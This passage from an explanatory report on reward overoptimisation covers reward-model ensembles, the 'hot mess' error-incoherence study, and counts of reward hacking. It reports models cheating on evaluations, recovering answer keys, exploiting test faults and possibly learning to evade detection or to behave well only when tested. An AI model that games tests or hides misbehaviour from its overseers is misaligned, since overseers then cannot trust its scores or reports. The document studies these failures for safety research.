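The proof bounds the gain twice, once through the budget and once through the data. For the budget, it uses the fact that a policy close to the starting policy cannot pick high rewards much more often than the starting policy does. More exactly, for any quantity f, its average under the new policy is at most K plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under the starting policy. Let f be t times the reward's excess over the mean, for some positive number t. The starting policy picks without regard to reward, so the properties of the normal distribution limit that logarithm to t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives

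gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2,

which is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

The limit from data comes from counting responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the labels carry no information about any others, whose expected reward is still the average. A policy can therefore gain only by picking a response that appears in the data and also suits the prompt. On average there are at most 2pM of these, and the policy can do no better than pick the best one. The highest of N independent normal rewards is typically about σ√(2 log N) above the mean. Repeating the minimisation with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K gives the other half of the bound. This half holds for any method of using the comparisons, because the argument assumes nothing about how the proxy learns.

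Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come close to the bound. They choose about √(2M) responses and compare every pair, which gives their complete ranking. The policy then draws up to e^K suitable responses at random and picks the highest-ranked one. When K and p√(2M) are both large, its gain is close to σ√(2 min{K, log(p√(2M))}), which falls short of the upper bound by a factor of at most about √2. The same rate holds when the labels contain random errors.

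Suppose p is 0.01. With 10,000 comparisons, the data limit the gain to 3.26σ, and a budget above 5.3 nats, equivalent to choosing the best of about 550 candidates, can't raise that limit. With 100,000 comparisons, the limit is 3.90σ and the matching budget is 7.6 nats, or about 5,400 candidates. Ten times the data thus justify searching about ten times as many candidates, but the limit rises by only 20%. Even with a perfect reward model, the gain would grow only in proportion to √K because exceptionally good answers are rare, so the slow growth isn't due only to a poor objective.

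Aouad and colleagues tested the part of the law that concerns data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They increased M from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each. They then generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, varied the amount of optimisation, and recorded the highest average gold score that each proxy reached. Besides best-of-n sampling, they tried *tilting*, which gives more weight to answers with higher proxy scores and approximates reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. In some runs they added noise that changed about a third of the labels. They fitted the peak scores with a + b × f(M) for several functions f. The table shows the R² of some of these fits, where 1 would be perfect.

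| Proxy | Labels | Method | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Exact | Best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B | Exact | Tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

Across the ten settings, the R² for √log M ranged from 0.947 to 0.992. Growth in proportion to M or √M clearly does not fit. The evidence that √log M fits better than log M is much weaker. For the smallest proxy, statistical tests could not distinguish the two, and log M fitted slightly better when the labels were noisy. For the two larger proxies with exact labels, the tests favoured √log M.

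The two laws are similar over the range tested, and the difference between them becomes large only far beyond that range. Under √log M, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons provides a third of the total improvement between 600 and 300,000. The next tenfold increase, to 3 million, would add about 9% less than the previous one. Under log M, every tenfold increase adds the same amount. Repeating the total improvement between 600 and 300,000 would take about 150 million comparisons under log M and about 1.2 billion under √log M.

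The peak scores are also somewhat optimistic, because the researchers used the gold model to find the best amount of optimisation for each proxy. A developer without a gold model could stop too early or too late. The theory also assumes that rewards are normally distributed, which did not hold exactly. For the four prompts the researchers examined, low gold scores were more common than in a normal distribution.

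### Ensembles and uncertainty penalties

Developers can also apply ensembles and pessimism, the earlier remedies for model exploitation, to reward models. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained groups of five proxies on the same data with different random seeds. They compared three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

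Suppose four reward models give an answer 2 points and the fifth gives it 7, while all five give another answer 2.5. The first answer ranks higher by mean score, 3 to 2.5, but the second ranks higher by lowest score, 2.5 to 2. The second also ranks higher by penalised mean, which subtracts half the variance, because the first answer's scores have a variance of 4 and its result falls to 1, while the second stays at 2.5.

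With a 7-billion-parameter gold model and up to 12,500 candidates, the two cautious rules showed no overoptimisation in best-of-n sampling. Because human annotators often disagree, Coste and colleagues also deliberately mislabelled 25% of the comparisons in some tests. With these noisy labels, the plain mean did overoptimise. Compared with the average single proxy, ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% with correct labels and about 75% with noisy ones. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but needed a small KL penalty to prevent it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which lowered the final score considerably.

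Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, got less encouraging results with preferences from real people. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed and trained five reward models from each. The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons of summaries, but they scored an optimised policy's outputs differently, especially when they came from different pretraining runs. Ensembles that combined different pretraining runs therefore worked better. In best-of-n sampling on the summaries, such an ensemble beat the starting policy 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble from a single pretraining run and 85.3% for a single reward model.

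Even the more varied ensembles shared some errors. In the helpful-assistant data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists. After reinforcement learning with an ensemble, about half of the assistant's answers were lists. Summaries became twice as long when the policy was optimised for quality, and shorter, with fewer numbers, when it was optimised for factual accuracy. All five reward models scored these changes highly, so the errors could not be detected from the mean score or from disagreement between the models. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the models all extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from the training data.

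A formula shows how much shared errors limit an ensemble. If J models have errors of equal variance σ² and average correlation ρ, the variance of their mean error is

σ²(1/J + ρ(J−1)/J).

As J grows, this falls towards a limit of ρσ². Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, found that four reward models were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. That corresponds to a ρ of about 0.56, so even an unlimited number of such models would be equivalent to only about 1.8 independent ones.

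Studying the scores also cannot reveal an error that all the models share. If every model rated confident answers one point too high, the scores would be the same as if confident answers really were one point better and the models made no such error. Afrin and Shihab prove this in general, so finding a shared error takes outside evidence of quality or further assumptions. They ran one test on school mathematics problems, whose answers they could check exactly. A small language model wrote 32 solutions to each of 120 problems, and about 37% of the problems had at least one correct solution. Choosing the solution with the highest mean score from five reward models gave a correct one for 10% of the problems, compared with 7.5% for the best single reward model. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores was clearly better than the mean, though with so few correct solutions the test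 could have missed moderate differences.

Other work reduces the computation needed for uncertainty estimates or extends them to new methods. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) replaces three reward models with one network that has three output layers, and gets similar gold scores. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) trains a single reward model to predict a range of scores, whose width measures its uncertainty. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) replaces the single reward score with a probability distribution, and derives from it the reward that a policy should optimise. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applies the lowest-score rule to the implied rewards of several DPO policies.

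All of these methods need errors to show up as uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* states this assumption explicitly: the expected size of the misspecification is limited by how much the value estimates and the human annotators disagree. Under that assumption, it reports up to 93.6% fewer reward-hacking incidents in simulated tasks. Eisenstein and colleagues found shared errors that violate this assumption.

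### Errors in the labels themselves

The gold-model experiments leave out one source of error by design. If h is the score people would give an answer on careful reflection, g the gold score and r the proxy score, then

r − h = (r − g) + (g − h).

The experiments measure r − g, which comes from finite data, random mistakes in the labels and proxies that are smaller than the gold model, so more data and capacity can reduce it. In a real system, g stands for whatever people's labels reward. As with the biased temperature reports discussed earlier, more labels of the same kind bring r closer to g but don't change g − h. The improvement with data that Gao, Aouad and their colleagues found is therefore compatible with claim B.

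Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work. They mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball without actually grasping it. Their riddle is another example. With 30,000 candidates, the proxy picked an answer about potholes that damage passing vehicles. The gold model scored this answer 0.55, above the 0.48 it gave "A sponge". The experiment therefore counts it as an improvement, although most people would presumably prefer "A sponge".

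Eisenstein and colleagues came closer to measuring the faults that preference labels encourage, because they used human labels and two different judges. One judge was a larger reward model trained on the same preferences as the ensembles. The other was a general language model not trained on those preferences, and by its judgments, further optimisation lowered the win rate in more cases. A judge trained on the same labels apparently fails to detect some of these faults, although the general model has its own biases.

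A small change to the gold-model design would allow a direct test of claim B. Coste and colleagues mislabelled comparisons at random. An experimenter could instead mislabel them in favour of the longer answer, and keep the original gold score as the measure of true performance. If claim B holds for such labels, the proxy would predict them more accurately as comparisons were added, but the peak gold score would level off below the peak reached with correct labels.

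## Measurements on large AI models in use

Nobody has a gold reward model for publicly released AI systems, but researchers can still examine the kinds of mistakes these systems make. A system with a wrong objective should err in the same direction every time. The asymmetry argument predicts that the objective's share of the error grows as models improve, so the remaining mistakes should become more consistent. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tested a closely related prediction in *The Hot Mess of AI* and found the opposite in several settings.

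### Consistent and inconsistent mistakes

Hägele and colleagues gave a model the same task at least 30 times and compared its results with the correct one. They then split the error into two parts,

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the correct one. Variance measures how widely individual results scatter around that average. *Error incoherence* is the total variance over a set of questions divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time, and 1 if its results are right on average, so that all the error comes from scatter.

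Suppose a model writes code that passes a test with probability p, and a pass scores 1 and a failure 0. The average score is 1 − p short of perfect, so the squared bias is (1 − p)². The variance is p(1 − p) and the total error is 1 − p, so incoherence, the share of the error due to variance, is p. Incoherence therefore rises as the model fails less often, from 0.2 at a 20% pass rate to 0.9 at a 90% pass rate. Over many tests, it also depends on how the failures are spread. With an average pass rate of 50%, incoherence is 0 if the model always passes the same half of the tests and always fails the rest, but 0.5 if it passes each test half the time.

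In the summer of 2025, Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models, which have up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), repairs to real software (SWE-bench), and questions about safety, such as whether the model would accept a change to its training objective. The results therefore describe models much weaker than the best ones of late 2026.

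### Longer reasoning and larger models

Error incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning on every kind of task. Questions that take longer are usually harder, so Hägele and colleagues also split the answers to each question at the median reasoning length. The longer answers were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were much less consistent, so difficulty alone can't explain the result. Longer reasoning still may not cause the incoherence, since a model whose reasoning has gone wrong may also write more. When the researchers used the models' settings to increase the amount of reasoning, incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

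The effect of model size is less clear. On MMLU, larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Bias fell at a similar rate on easy and hard questions, while variance fell much more slowly on the hard ones. Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models mostly showed the same pattern, except for Llama 3 on the hardest MMLU questions.

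Part of the rise in incoherence on hard questions may come from larger models being right more often. If a small model always gives the same wrong answer and a larger one gives the right answer 40% of the time, incoherence rises from 0 to 0.4 under the pass-or-fail calculation above.

Inconsistent mistakes are also easier to remove than consistent ones. When Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to each GPQA question, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, but the bias did not change. Averaging reward labels likewise reduces noise but not bias. Averaging works less well for an agent that acts in the world, because it often cannot undo its first attempt before making a second.

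### A model that imitates an optimiser

In a synthetic experiment, variance clearly came to dominate as models grew. Hägele and colleagues wrote a program that started from random points on a bowl-shaped surface in four dimensions and took small steps of fixed length towards the lowest point. They trained transformers of 47,000 to 5 million parameters to predict each step from the current position. Each model then took 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points, and the researchers measured where it ended up.

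Larger models did better, and their bias fell much faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learned the right target sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably. If that were true of AI systems in general, the failures of very capable models would look more like accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

However, these models always chose the most probable next digit, so the same starting point always led to the same path. The variance must therefore come mainly from differences between starting points. If a model always stopped a little short of the lowest point, whichever side it came from, its end points would average out to the right place. The measure would then count this consistent error entirely as variance.

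### Bias against an answer key and bias in a reward

The results challenge the idea that more capable models inevitably make more consistent errors. They bear less directly on what happens when the training objective is wrong. Hägele and colleagues divide the bias into two parts,

bias = deviation from the training objective + deviation of that objective from the intended one.

They believe their tasks involved no meaningful misspecification, so the bias they measured belongs almost entirely to the first part. That part includes goals that form inside a model during training, like the habit of running to the right in CoinRun, as well as missing knowledge. A model that has never learned a fact may give the same wrong answer 30 times, and more data could correct this.

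The variance in the earlier thermostat example came from limited data, whereas Hägele and colleagues measured how much the results of a single trained model vary. Their split therefore doesn't separate prediction errors from errors in the objective.

They worry that when the objective is poorly specified, the second part of the bias would come to dominate, because the variance and the first part both shrink towards zero as models become more capable. This is the asymmetry argument's prediction about shares of the error, which they did not test. A made-up example shows how this prediction could fit with their measurements. The last column adds an error of 0.4 from the objective, in the same direction as the model's own bias.

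| Model | Bias from training | Variance | Incoherence, right objective | Incoherence, wrong objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.5 | 0.25 | 50% | 24% |
| Medium | 0.05 | 0.09 | 97% | 31% |
| Large | 0 | 0.01 | 100% | 6% |

From the small to the medium model, incoherence rises even with the wrong objective, because the model's own bias falls fastest. With the large model, the flaw in the objective causes 94% of the error. A researcher who had measured only the small and medium models would have wrongly expected incoherence to keep rising.

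### Criticism of the "hot mess" result

The essay *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects to the word "incoherence", which in ordinary English describes an agent that can't pursue a goal effectively. The paper's definition would make a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 almost completely incoherent, even though it hardly ever fails. The essay also argues that the abstract emphasises the minority of experiments in which larger models were more incoherent. With Gemma 3, for example, incoherence fell with model size in four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly in the hardest group.

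Another objection is that the small models in the synthetic experiment missed the target because they couldn't follow the path, not because they had a different goal. Their bias was a lack of ability, so its rapid fall tells us little about whether capable systems will pursue the right goals. The essay adds that the paper doesn't consider models that deliberately behave well during tests. Such a model would give the expected answers, so neither its bias nor its variance would reveal its goal.

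In the discussion below the essay, one of the researchers accepted that the term had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact name. The researcher also conceded that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for alignment, especially of superintelligent systems. In the revised summary, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship between model intelligence and error incoherence "inconsistent". They identify the effect of long tasks as their most robust finding, and the evidence seems to support that emphasis.

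According to the revised summary, if capable systems are unlikely to pursue goals nobody trained them for, research on badly chosen training goals becomes relatively more important.

### Counting attempts to cheat

Reward hacking is a more direct sign of a wrong objective, because the model gets a high score without doing what the task's designers wanted. METR, which evaluates AI models independently of their developers, searched for it in runs by OpenAI's o3 and reported the results in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). The number of cases it found depended heavily on how it searched. On a set of research tasks, METR first inspected runs with suspiciously high scores. It then read every run in the three groups of tasks where it had found cheating, and found far more, because many attempts to cheat had failed and left the score low. On another set of tasks, most scores were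 pass or fail, so a high score didn't help identify cheating, and METR used a second model to flag suspicious runs. Selecting runs by high score and using the second model both also flagged many runs with no cheating.

The rate of successful cheating can rise even as models try to cheat less often. Suppose one model tries to cheat in 20% of runs and succeeds in a tenth of those attempts, while its successor tries in 10% and succeeds in half. Successful cheating has risen from 2% of runs to 5%, although attempts have halved. Anthropic's review of Claude Opus 4.6 on the BrowseComp test found eighteen attempts to recover the answer key, of which two succeeded, so counting only successes would have missed most of the attempts.

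This example comes from MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), which also quotes METR's finding that the same model tried to hack the reward in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of another test, MirrorCode. This figure can't be compared with rates from other tests, which may offer fewer opportunities to cheat or forbid it more clearly. If designers then remove loopholes from a test, a later model may also cheat less even if it is just as inclined to cheat.

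Another weakness of collections of cases is that they can't show how often incidents happen. METR (2026), in its June progress report, draws incidents from developers' system cards (the safety documents published with new models), private reports by companies, and its own tests. These cases show what models sometimes do, but no one knows how many ordinary runs took place for each incident, and a company that searches harder will find more.

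Establishing a trend would require the same tasks, instructions and detection method for each model. METR's evaluations of software skills come closest, since METR has tested many models on one set of tasks and has reviewers check the runs.

### One model with three very different scores

METR summarises these evaluations with a *time horizon*, which measures task difficulty by how long the tasks take a skilled person. METR fits a curve to the model's success rate on tasks of different lengths, and the 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the model gets six runs at each task. Software and human evaluators flag possible cheating, and several reviewers then check the flagged runs and change scores where necessary.

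In June 2026, METR (2026) applied this method to GPT-5.6 Sol, a new OpenAI model. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software, though it did not publish the rate. Cheating means exploiting faults in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. The resulting time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored the runs in which it detected cheating.

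| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Runs discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours | not reported |

A hypothetical task shows why the three rules give such different results. In six runs, a model solves the task properly twice, cheats three times and fails once. Its success rate is 33% if cheating counts as failure, 83% if it counts as success, and 67% if the evaluator discards the runs with cheating. If the model cheats in all six runs, the first two rules give 0% and 100%, and the third leaves no data. The third rule left METR with no data on several long tasks because GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in every run, and these tasks have the most effect on a long time horizon.

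METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the 24-fold difference between results under different rules is not reliable either. Based on the general trend and other benchmark results that OpenAI shared, METR judged that the model was not far beyond the state of the art. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the usual rule puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6.

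In reward-model terms, the score that counts cheating as success is the proxy, and the score after human review is an imperfect stand-in for true performance. The usual rule of counting cheating as failure may understate a model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Reviewers may also miss some of the cheating, which would make the score overstate the model's ability.

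For a rough comparison with an earlier model, *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code* (Smith) gives GPT-5.4 a horizon of 5.7 hours under the usual rule and 13 hours with cheating counted as success. The article is labelled as AI-generated, so these figures are less reliable than METR's own. If they are right, the difference between the two scores grew from about 7 hours to more than 250, but the reviewed score also doubled. The proxy gap would then have grown while true performance rose, which is milder than overoptimisation.

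Two models are too few to establish a trend, and METR had not published a horizon for GPT-5.5, the model between them, when it updated its list in May 2026. METR says the list should not be treated as a complete record of the most capable models.

### Why changes between models are hard to interpret

Pan and colleagues wrote down the true reward for their traffic simulator, but no one can do that for a released assistant that millions of people use for different purposes. Reviewers can often recognise that a model has cheated on a test, but they have much more difficulty telling whether a long report is subtly wrong in a way its reader will like. Counts of reward hacking therefore probably leave out more of the subtle cases than the crude ones.

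Developers also change many things between one model and the next. A new model may be larger, have had more reinforcement learning, and have had extra training against the kinds of cheating found in the last one. That extra training may reduce cheating even if greater capability increases it, while a new kind of training task may increase cheating regardless of capability. Comparing two models built on the same base, only one of which had further reinforcement learning, would give better evidence about optimisation pressure than comparing successive products. METR believes that prompts and task instructions also influence how often models cheat.

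A falling rate of detected cheating could also mean that detection has become worse. Wang and colleagues suggest that models and the systems that evaluate them adapt to each other in training and may settle on shared blind spots. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly, because this suggests that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch more serious problems. METR would be more concerned if future models showed far fewer of these tendencies, since they might have learned to evade detection. Either a rise or a fall in detected cheating can therefore be a bad sign, and evaluators need access to the developer's internal systems to tell why the rate changed.

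METR says a traditional pre-release evaluation can't settle the question because it doesn't include such deep access. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI let METR use the model and read its unedited reasoning, and told METR about some internal incidents. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication. METR reports that this review did not change the post's conclusions or tone. It also cautions that the public should not rely on this kind of evaluation as formal oversight.

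### Agents without a separate dynamics model

Most of these systems plan without an explicit dynamics model like the Indiana controller's. A language-model agent reads the record of a task so far and produces its next action. It may predict the results of an action while it reasons, but what it has learned about how software behaves is stored in the same network that chooses its actions. So a researcher can't replace its predictions with better ones and leave everything else unchanged, as Lambert and colleagues could with their cart-and-pole models.

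This makes the two errors hard to separate. An agent that understands how a test program works can use that knowledge to fix the code being tested or to get around the test. More training on software tasks is likely to improve the knowledge, and it may also strengthen the habit of seeking a high score by any means that works. If the next model cheats more often, researchers cannot tell from the frequency alone whether it has become better at predicting what the test program will accept or more inclined to exploit it.
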